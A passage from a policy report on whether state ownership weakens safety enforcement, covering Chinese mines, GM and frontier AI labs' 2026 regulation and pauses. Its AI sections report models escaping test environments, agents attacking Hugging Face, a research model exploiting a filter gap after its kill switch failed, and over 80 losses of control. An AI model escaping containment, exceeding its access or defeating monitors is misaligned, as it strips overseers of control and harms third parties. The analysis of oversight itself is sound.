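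The study isn't a clean test of state ownership. The sellers were "public utilities", which in the US means companies that serve the public at regulated prices, and private shareholders already owned most of them. The New York Power Authority, a state body, sold two reactors in 2000, but two are too few to support a general conclusion. Price regulation also ended with the sales, and ownership became more concentrated. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, note that most of the old utilities had owned only one or two reactors. A company that owns ten can apply what it learns at one to the others.

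The new owners also had a commercial reason to be careful. In the 2011 version of the paper, Hausman described the argument that they would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales for each day it is shut down. A utility with regulated prices, by contrast, could often recover some of its costs from customers.

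This is evidence that profit-seeking owners don't always cut back on safety. But no reactor melted down during these years, so the study could measure only more ordinary signs of safety. An owner could improve on all of these and still neglect a precaution against a once-in-a-thousand-years accident.

### Former mayors in the boardroom

Political connections were associated with a much larger difference in safety at Chinese companies. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) studied 276 listed companies in mining, metals, chemicals, construction and similar industries from 2008 to 2013. It counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of the company's home city, or had held an equal or higher post in provincial or central government.

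Connected companies had 0.084 worker deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others. After adjusting for size, industry, province and other differences, Fisman and Wang found that the connected companies' death rate was about three times as high. Companies that gained or lost a connected executive during the study had death rates more than twice as high in the years they were connected, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because connected companies were in more dangerous businesses. Differences in reporting probably don't explain the result either, because connected companies also had more accidents that killed at least three people, which are harder to hide.

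Fisman and Wang had no complete inspection records, so they searched newspapers for reports of major safety violations. Among companies that gained or lost a connection, they found reports in 4.6 per cent of the years without a worker's death when the company was unconnected, and in none when it was connected, though that difference could be chance. In years when workers died, the figure was about 16 per cent whether or not the company was connected. A connection may therefore protect a company from inspectors until someone is killed. Investors seem to have expected this, because connected companies' shares fell almost 9 per cent relative to other companies' in the 30 trading days after a fatal accident.

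Once Fisman and Wang accounted for connections, they found no clear link between state shareholding and the death rate, although in some comparisons companies with larger state stakes were more likely to have at least one death. This is consistent with the view that shares matter less than relationships, but state ownership may still contribute to the harm. The state owned an average of 30 per cent of the connected companies and 17 per cent of the others. If state shareholders bring former officials into management, some of the harm attributed to connections would be due to ownership.

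The study also shows how a government might correct the problem. From 2004 Beijing gave each province a ceiling on workplace deaths, and by mid-2014, 20 of 31 provinces had made officials' promotion depend on meeting their targets. In provinces that adopted these "no safety, no promotion" rules during the study period, the death rate fell from 0.166 to 0.027 per 1,000 employees at connected companies and from 0.025 to 0.017 at other companies. The provinces chose when to adopt the rules, so other changes may have contributed to the decline.

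Under the new rules, connected companies became less likely than other companies to receive pollution fines. Fisman and Wang interpret this as connected companies shifting their influence from avoiding safety rules to avoiding environmental ones.

Officials also seem to watch their rivals. Shi and Xi found in *Race to Safety* that coal mine deaths in a Chinese city tended to be high when they were high in other cities of the same province. If officials try only to do no worse than their neighbours, safety enforcement can stay lax across a whole province.

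### Large state mines and small village mines

China's large state coal mines were much safer than its small local ones. In *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (2006), the political scientist Shaoguang Wang wrote that the large mines were as safe as those in advanced countries, while the small private or illegal ones were potential death traps. According to a 2005 U.S. congressional hearing record, the Chinese government had some control over safety in large state mines but virtually none in small private mines, where most fatal accidents happened.

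Size could explain much of this. Most individually owned mines had fewer than ten workers, and many small mines lacked proper ventilation or a licence. Small mines were also much harder to inspect because there were so many of them. China had 656 large "key" state mines and 21,759 registered township and village mines, so an agency that could visit every key mine once a month would need almost three years to visit every registered small mine once.

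The division between public and private mines is also unclear. Townships and villages owned many of the small mines, so some of the most dangerous mines were, in a sense, publicly owned. Some state mines hired out individual shafts to managers who ran them as private businesses. According to Shaoguang Wang, managers paid less attention to safety once state mines had to compete in the market, even at key pits with excellent records. The state still owned those pits, so ownership alone hadn't kept them safe.

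A fairer test would compare large state mines with large private ones in similar rock, or follow the same mine before and after a sale. Without such a test, the coal figures are better evidence that mines are safer when they are large and well equipped than that state ownership makes them safer.

Coal mining has since become far safer. Jiemian's Hou reports that deaths fell from 7,000 in 2002 to 245 in 2022. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, partly credits economic development and changes in the labour market for the improvement, but considers the state's commitment central to its speed and size. The coal ministry had been responsible for both safety and production until Beijing separated them, and in 2001 a new safety agency took over enforcement.

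The conflict persisted. In February 2023, a collapse at an opencast mine killed 53 people, equal to more than a fifth of the previous year's national total. Hou notes that some provinces had been pressing mines to keep up supplies. A government that needs coal can push for output whether or not it owns the mine.

### General Motors and AIG

The US government has also regulated companies it majority-owned, holding about 60 per cent of General Motors and up to 92 per cent of AIG.

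The government limited its control over both companies. At GM, the Treasury promised to stay out of daily business and vote only on directors, major transactions and a few other governance matters. At AIG, three independent trustees voted the government's shares until 2011. The government sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, making an overall profit of about $22.7 billion on the rescue. It sold its last GM shares a year later, at a loss of more than $10 billion.

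Throughout this period, some GM cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position, which stopped the engine and disabled the airbags. The company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The federal car safety agency considered a formal investigation in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. GM began its recall in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares.

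The agency made its first decision before the government owned any of GM, so it may simply have missed the pattern twice, though the timing looks suspicious. The stake didn't give the government useful inside information. The Treasury had helped choose the board, but GM's own inquiry found that the directors first heard about the switch in February 2014. Government directors under the Sanders bill might not hear about a failed test either.

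Republicans in Congress suggested that the agency had protected GM, which the government partly owned, in its handling of another car, the Chevrolet Volt. A Volt caught fire in June 2011, three weeks after a government crash test, and the public didn't learn of it until November. The agency denied protecting GM, and closed its investigation of the Volt in January 2012 without finding a defect.

The clearest special treatment was a tax exemption. Companies usually lose much of the right to use past tax losses when their ownership changes. The Treasury exempted companies it had rescued from this rule, which let GM keep about $45 billion in past losses and other tax benefits. This made GM's shares more valuable while the government was preparing to sell them.

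None of these cases shows that ownership weakened safety enforcement. Researchers could test that by comparing how often complaints led to investigations at GM before, during and after the government's ownership. Ford would make a good comparison, since the government took no shares in it.

### Rare disasters and other people's losses

Lenient enforcement could carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on what kind of accident might happen. Regulators fined public power plants and hospitals for violations less often than private ones, and politically connected Chinese companies seem to have faced less scrutiny in years without deaths. A frontier developer may go many years without a serious accident, and a friendly regulator could overlook missed safety tests throughout that time.

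Correction after an accident carries over much less well to AI. In China, politically connected companies lost their protection after workers died, and their connected executives often left. But an AI developer's first serious accident could cause an epidemic, and punishing the developer afterwards would do little for the victims.

The promotion rule also depended on deaths that officials could count every year. Suppose a careful regulator leaves a 1 per cent yearly chance of an AI disaster and a careless one leaves a 3 per cent chance. Over four years, the careful regulator has a 96 per cent chance of seeing no disaster and the careless one has an 89 per cent chance, so nearly everyone would earn promotion. A government could instead judge officials by whether developers completed their tests, but the Chinese pollution fines suggest a risk that a developer might do every test that counted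 towards the official's promotion and neglect its security.

Hausman's finding applies only to some AI risks. A developer loses sales when its service breaks down, so it has good reason to prevent breakdowns. It loses far less if a stranger uses its model to make a pathogen and nobody can trace the attack. If a government could order a dangerous model offline, the developer would have more of a reactor owner's incentive to be careful.

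The effect could be small or large. Suppose a private developer skips 10 per cent of its required tests. If state ownership made the same difference as it does to monitoring violations at water utilities, a state-owned developer would skip about 13 per cent. If political connections affected skipped tests as much as they affected deaths at Chinese companies, a connected developer would skip 20 to 30 per cent. Frontier developers resemble those companies more than they resemble water utilities, since they seek profit and their executives know senior officials. Such relationships can exist without state shares, as they did when OpenAI discussed a model release and a possible stake with the same cabinet members. A stake would do more damage if it brought the company closer to its regulators than if an arm's-length fund held it.

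The safety advantage of large state mines probably wouldn't carry over to frontier AI. Frontier developers are few and large whoever owns them, so a regulator can already find them. Judging their safety is harder, because no instrument measures a model's dangerous capabilities as reliably as a mine inspector can measure the methane in a tunnel. An AI inspector therefore has to rely more on judgement, and one who wanted to favour a state-backed developer could accept an easier test.

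## How safety requirements reach privately financed labs

A government that owns no part of a lab can still pass laws, set terms as a customer and go to court. The lab's own directors and investors can also restrain it. Events at American labs in 2026 tested all of these controls. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped their test environments that summer, and that some broke into real computer systems. By the end of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work.

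### Four laws and their fines

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't forbid developers from releasing a model that fails its tests.

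New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect in 2027. New York's RAISE Act also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor inside the company can find out whether it ran the tests it promised, which a regulator can't learn from the published framework alone.

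The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to withdraw it from the European market. But these duties apply to models that a developer offers in Europe, so they may not cover a model that an American lab uses only in-house.

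The American fines are small relative to a large lab's revenue. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. A developer with $20 billion a year in sales takes in that much every 26 minutes. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which for the same developer would be $600 million, or 11 days of sales.

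If skipping a test and releasing early were worth $200 million to that developer, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if the regulator were certain to catch it. The European fine would deter it if the developer saw more than a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount.

Safety laws have at least changed what labs publish. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. A separate, voluntary document, the Preparedness Framework, describes the company's own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. California can punish a developer for breaking the framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, but it may not be able to punish OpenAI for breaking a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

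### An attack below the reporting threshold

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for about two and a half days. California officials said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, losing control of a model generally counts as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or killed.

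Lobbying helps explain why SB 53 is so narrow. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after eight of California's members of Congress intervened. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators then weakened SB 53 under pressure from the technology industry, trading away some of its safety and liability provisions. OpenAI also opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

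The state then turned to older laws. In November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

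California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents once, the total would be at most $200,000, though courts can also count each misleading statement or each customer it reached. An injunction is a greater threat to OpenAI. A judge could order specific safeguards and punish the company for ignoring the order. Such an order would be closer to a binding safety requirement than anything in SB 53.

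Bonta has had trouble finding out what happened. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports his office's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A government director on OpenAI's board might have learned about the 80 incidents without a subpoena, but probably wouldn't have heard about the Hugging Face attack any sooner, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened.

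### Reviews by request

The federal government has reviewed models before release, though no law requires it. The review system President Trump set up in June is voluntary, but OpenAI agreed that month to hold back GPT-5.6. Officials wanted to approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). SB 53 gives California no such control over who can use a new model.

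A lab has good reasons to agree to such a request. The Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline with export controls in the same year, and other agencies decide on contracts and data centres. These powers make the reviews stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests. But outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are, since Altman didn't say what OpenAI changed during the GPT-5.6 talks. A president who lost interest in the danger could also stop making these requests.

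Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to make this power formal. He proposes letting the government block both commercial releases and training inside a company, under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland (2026), responding for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees that the government should have the power. But he thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of measuring AI risks is so immature.

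**Purchasing** is a weaker tool so far. A federal agency could refuse to buy a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities. The purchasing rules that agencies had to adopt by March 2026 instead require language models to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Like the Chinese regulator's rules, they focus on what chatbots say. The Pentagon even used its position as a customer against a safeguard when it punished Anthropic for refusing to change its product. Labs that sell mainly to businesses and consumers can also do without some government contracts.

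### A foundation and a trust

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual structures meant to stop them from making every decision for profit. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the company that builds the models, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured these protections in October 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. The federal government got its golden share in U.S. Steel similarly, by controlling an approval the company wanted. Unlike the golden share, the veto at OpenAI is held by the company's own directors, so the two states can't use it themselves.

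Executives still make the ordinary decisions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board committee oversees those leaders. When the new structure took effect, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so a committee member who wanted to stop a release would often be overruling her colleagues.

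The committee also depends on the staff who test the models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI's board has tried to use its full power once, in November 2023, when the directors of the non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them. Investors pressed for his return, nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The episode showed that directors who answer to no shareholder can still lose to people who can take the company's staff elsewhere, although the dispute wasn't about a failed safety test. A government that owned half of OpenAI would also face the threat of staff leaving.

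Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to choose a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees own no shares. The trust can't veto a particular model, so trustees who thought a release was too dangerous would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the model could be released before they succeeded. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026) ends with the trust's comments on the company's record. No one outside the company has reported the trust blocking anything.

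### Five delays in one autumn

The labs' own decisions did more to slow frontier AI in 2026 than any of these laws. OpenAI had already announced in August that it would slow some of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might reach OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking ability. The table lists what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed over the next three months.

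| Company | What it held back | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced 28 September | The model was more persistent, but not safe enough |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Disclosed 30 November | Filters against misuse weren't good enough |
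| Anthropic | Full internal use of one frontier model | Disclosed 30 November | Testing and monitoring needed more time |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to at least January | Security of the weights and quality of alignment |

As far as is publicly known, the companies made all five decisions themselves. No regulator ordered any of them, and neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's trust is known to have ordered one.

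OpenAI stopped training after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* adds that the model found a gap in the system that filters internet addresses, and that the company's kill switch failed. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had more safeguards, and resumed after 11 days. It has since built a system that it says can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

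Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word for most of this. The company set the condition for restarting training, judged that the condition had been met, and later described the repairs. If employees and managers disagree about whether to disclose an incident, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, decides. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release, but those tests wouldn't show whether training really stopped on 20 September.

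The pause may also have cost OpenAI less than it seems. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier that month OpenAI had stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. Chips that weren't training a model could have served paying customers, although nobody has shown that OpenAI used them that way.

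OpenAI's staff seem to have influenced its decision to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company held the model back after its researchers raised security concerns. Others had already resigned or warned the public. Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so they can put pressure on a lab even if no law backs them and they own no shares. But staff can also use that power to speed a company up, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees used it to undo a board decision.

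Anthropic's training delay is easier for outsiders to check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who have roughly the same access as employees. According to CyberScoop, they include METR, SecureBio and Accenture. The evaluators should be able to see whether the training run has started, and so should the cloud companies that supply the chips. But the evaluators can't order Anthropic to wait, and no law requires the company to keep them.

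Amodei says that no safety incident caused the six-week pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage describing six weeks as very substantial, because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei's company could extend the pause if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by January.

### A promise dropped and a delay worth three days

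Nine months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It gave up this voluntary commitment when keeping it became inconvenient, and it later delayed a model although no commitment required it to. The company's written policy would have been little help to an outsider trying to predict the delay.

Anthropic now sets itself goals that it can revise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal from February to build an internal method that finds holes in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The company set a deadline of January 2027 and announced in October that it had succeeded. The goal is demanding and fairly specific, but Anthropic chose it, designed the comparison and judged the result.

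The training delay will probably do little to slow dangerous AI. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the median postponement of dangerous capabilities at two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is so short because only one training run has to wait. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the better methods in January, so the company recovers most of the six weeks.

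A shorter wait can do more if it applies to every model. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. The table gives the project's median estimates, all very uncertain, of what such waiting periods would achieve.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
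| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Each new model helps build the next, so a wait between models also slows every later step. A law requiring such waits could therefore achieve much more than a single pause, if Congress passed it and someone could check how labs use their models internally.

The length of the delay is only one measure of success. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect its weights and improve alignment, and six weeks of security work could matter a great deal if it stopped a thief from copying the model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. Those reassignments could slow its next models more than the delay itself.

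### What investors learned, and what they did

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, which gave outsiders another way to check on it. A company that misleads investors in a securities filing can face lawsuits that cost far more than a state AI fine, so its filings deserve more trust than its blog posts. Anthropic told investors in October that its Claude models had written over 90 per cent of the code its staff contributed in September. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a judgement it based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones.

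A regulator can learn a lot from these facts about how fast the company is moving. But securities law protects investors from being misled about the risk to their money, and it does not require a company that honestly discloses a danger to reduce it. No shareholder is known to have forced a safety change at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Investors didn't punish Anthropic for slowing down either. Its shares rose roughly 7 per cent at the market open on the day it announced the training delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially because some buyers may have been reacting to unconfirmed weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The delay also didn't take any existing product off sale.

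Still, the reaction is relevant to the worry that a government with shares would resist delays. If short delays don't change the share price, or even raise it, a government shareholder has less reason to resist them. Recalling a model that already earns billions would be a harder test, and no listed lab has yet had to do that.

### Protection without a state shareholder

Some people think private labs are easier to regulate because the state has nothing invested in them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports this view, because Attorney General Rob Bonta's office could accuse the company of endangering the public without any state fund losing money on OpenAI shares. Similarly, the Commerce Department could take Anthropic's models offline without reducing the value of its own assets.

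The usual reply is that private labs are protected too. Governments tax their profits, and the US government wants them to stay ahead of China. Amodei himself appeals to this kind of rivalry when he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The industry also spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, a hundred times California's maximum fine for a violation. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

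The reply is convincing about how governments write the rules. Lobbying helped produce a law so narrow that hundreds of agents could attack another company without triggering a report. The reply is less convincing about enforcement, because California still took legal action against OpenAI after finding laws that might apply, while American environmental regulators fined public power plants and hospitals less often than private ones for breaking the same rules. One lawsuit can't settle the matter, but private labs may be protected mostly by weak rules, and state-owned firms more by weak enforcement.

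If so, selling the government a stake would add the second kind of protection without removing the first, because the lab could still hire lobbyists and cite competition with China.

The labs have recently asked for stricter rules themselves. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. A lab that expects to slow down anyway has good reason to want a law that would slow its rivals too. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator on AI, is less willing to trust the labs' restraint, writing in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that goes against its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

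The safety rules these labs face will depend a lot on whether Congress lets states keep their own AI laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. If Congress overrode state laws, labs would answer mainly to the federal government. That would matter more if the federal government had bought shares in them, because California, which owns no shares in OpenAI, could no longer enforce stricter rules when federal officials chose not to.

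## How state-backed and private developers compare on safety

If state money affects how careful developers are, state-backed and private developers should differ in what they test, publish and hold back. China offers the best comparison, because both kinds of developer there work under the same laws. Z.ai, which took money from several city governments, and Alibaba, which funds its models from its own business, have almost identical scores in the best-known ranking of AI companies' safety. Scores differ much more between countries, but those differences don't correspond to who owns the developers.

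### What the safety index measures

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index uses evidence up to 3 June, so DeepSeek's grades cover the period before the company had any state shareholders. Seven outside experts grade the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The overall score is the average of the six grades, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. The table shows the overall scores and the grades in three of the areas.

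| Developer | Home country | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | D- | D |
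| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score, but publication affects much more of it because the experts also judge a company's testing, framework and governance mostly from what it has made public. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A lab that ran thorough pathogen tests but didn't disclose them could get the same F for risk assessment as a lab that ran none.

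Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark scores, which come from running standard tests on the models. All four belong to the "current harms" area, which also covers privacy, military work and past incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta in this area, although Meta is well ahead of them overall. The Chinese developers' low ranking may therefore partly reflect how little they publish.

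Leading Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to just 31 of them, and only nine of those results were out by launch day. The companies may have tested more models privately. Counting releases also gives a minor update the same weight as a flagship model, so the figures probably understate how often companies publish results for their most important models.

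### Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek

The gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is 0.01 points. If five experts graded an area, a D- instead of a D from one of them would have lowered Z.ai's overall score by that much. Unlike Alibaba and DeepSeek, Z.ai also answered the institute's survey, which earns credit on one of the indicators.

None of the three has published a safety framework, and the index gives them almost identical advice. It attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. This fits the view that a state's aims matter more than its shareholdings, since all three seem to do roughly what the regulator asks.

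DeepSeek's score is lower, but private funding doesn't explain this well, because Alibaba is private too. Alibaba has a security team and safety staff working on its Qwen models, and it disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek was a small lab inside a hedge fund and had never had to explain itself to outside investors.

Z.ai's safety grade also fell despite its state funding. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival. Seven months later, Z.ai got an F for existential safety and its overall grade had dropped from D to D-, while Alibaba's stayed at D-.

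This comparison is between developers with more state money and those with less, rather than between state and private companies. Z.ai has both state and private investors, and the state has a golden share in an Alibaba media unit. Three developers are also far too few to show a modest effect.

### Shanghai's red lines

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that the city government supports, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI. None of those three companies has published such a framework. The framework sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and lower "yellow lines" that act as early warnings. A model below the yellow line can go ahead with routine precautions, while one between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and controlled use. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and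 loss of control.

The laboratory also tested models from several companies against these lines. It found that none crossed a red line, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and it couldn't rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The Chinese regulator's list of 31 test risks leaves out these dangers.

This is the best evidence in China that a state-funded developer can be more careful than private ones. But the laboratory is an odd comparison for Alibaba. Its researchers earn their reputations by publishing, and it doesn't depend on selling access to its models, so it loses little by announcing that a model is risky. Its framework is also general guidance for developers, so writing it did not commit the laboratory to delaying any particular release. A better test would be a state-funded company with customers waiting that applied the red lines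 to its own product.

Most other state-affiliated developers aren't working on comparable systems. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* found three models from China Mobile, five from China Telecom and seven from the computer maker Inspur in the government's registry of AI models. These companies mainly seem to be building infrastructure and applications. A model that handles telephone customers' complaints doesn't need a pathogen test, so not reporting one isn't evidence of how careful its developer is.

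### Promises made in Seoul and Beijing

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's list of signers included three with strong state links: Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. The institute is a government research centre that builds the Falcon models.

In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, each company promises to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to specify which risks the company would find intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below the intolerable level. The details were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

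Four more companies joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows which of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025. The table groups the companies by financing and, separately, by country.

| Group of signers | Companies | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state links (Zhipu, G42, Technology Innovation Institute) | 3 | 1 |
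| All others | 17 | 11 |
| Chinese (Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI) | 3 | 0 |
| All others | 17 | 12 |

Only one of the three state-linked signers, G42, had published. That is a low rate, but three companies picked at random from the 20 would do no better about a third of the time. None of the Chinese companies had published, a result that three random picks would match only about 5 per cent of the time. Neither comparison proves much with groups this small, and it is debatable which companies count as state-linked. Mistral, for example, which hadn't published either, has France's state investment bank among its shareholders.

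The two Abu Dhabi developers share a government but made different choices about publishing. G42 may have had a stronger reason to publish, because it needed American chips and had already given security assurances in its deal with Microsoft. The Technology Innovation Institute was further from the frontier and may not have thought its models posed severe risks. G42's record could therefore be due as much to US control of chips as to the Emirati state's role in the company.

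Zhipu's case is more awkward for supporters of state investment. In early 2025 it missed the deadline to publish its framework, and in March three city governments invested in it. Any of them could have made publication a condition of investing. Zhipu still hadn't published a framework by June 2026.

China's own industry commitments are less demanding. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed AI safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed trade body. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and be more open about their systems. The commitments don't include publishing a framework or setting a level of risk at which a company would stop. State-backed and private developers signed the same document, so it can't be used to compare them on safety. One of the experts on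 the AI Safety Index dismissed the commitments signed by developers without a framework as "generic".

The state has begun to test models. CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, invited companies to register models for assessment in June and July 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. That could allow a direct comparison under one set of tests, but companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a state-led benchmark that covers data leaks and false information generated by AI systems. Both are real problems, but neither would make a government want to stop a release.

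### Moonshot removes its hacking data

Moonshot made the clearest safety decision by a Chinese developer in 2026. The national AI fund had led a funding round in the company by October, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

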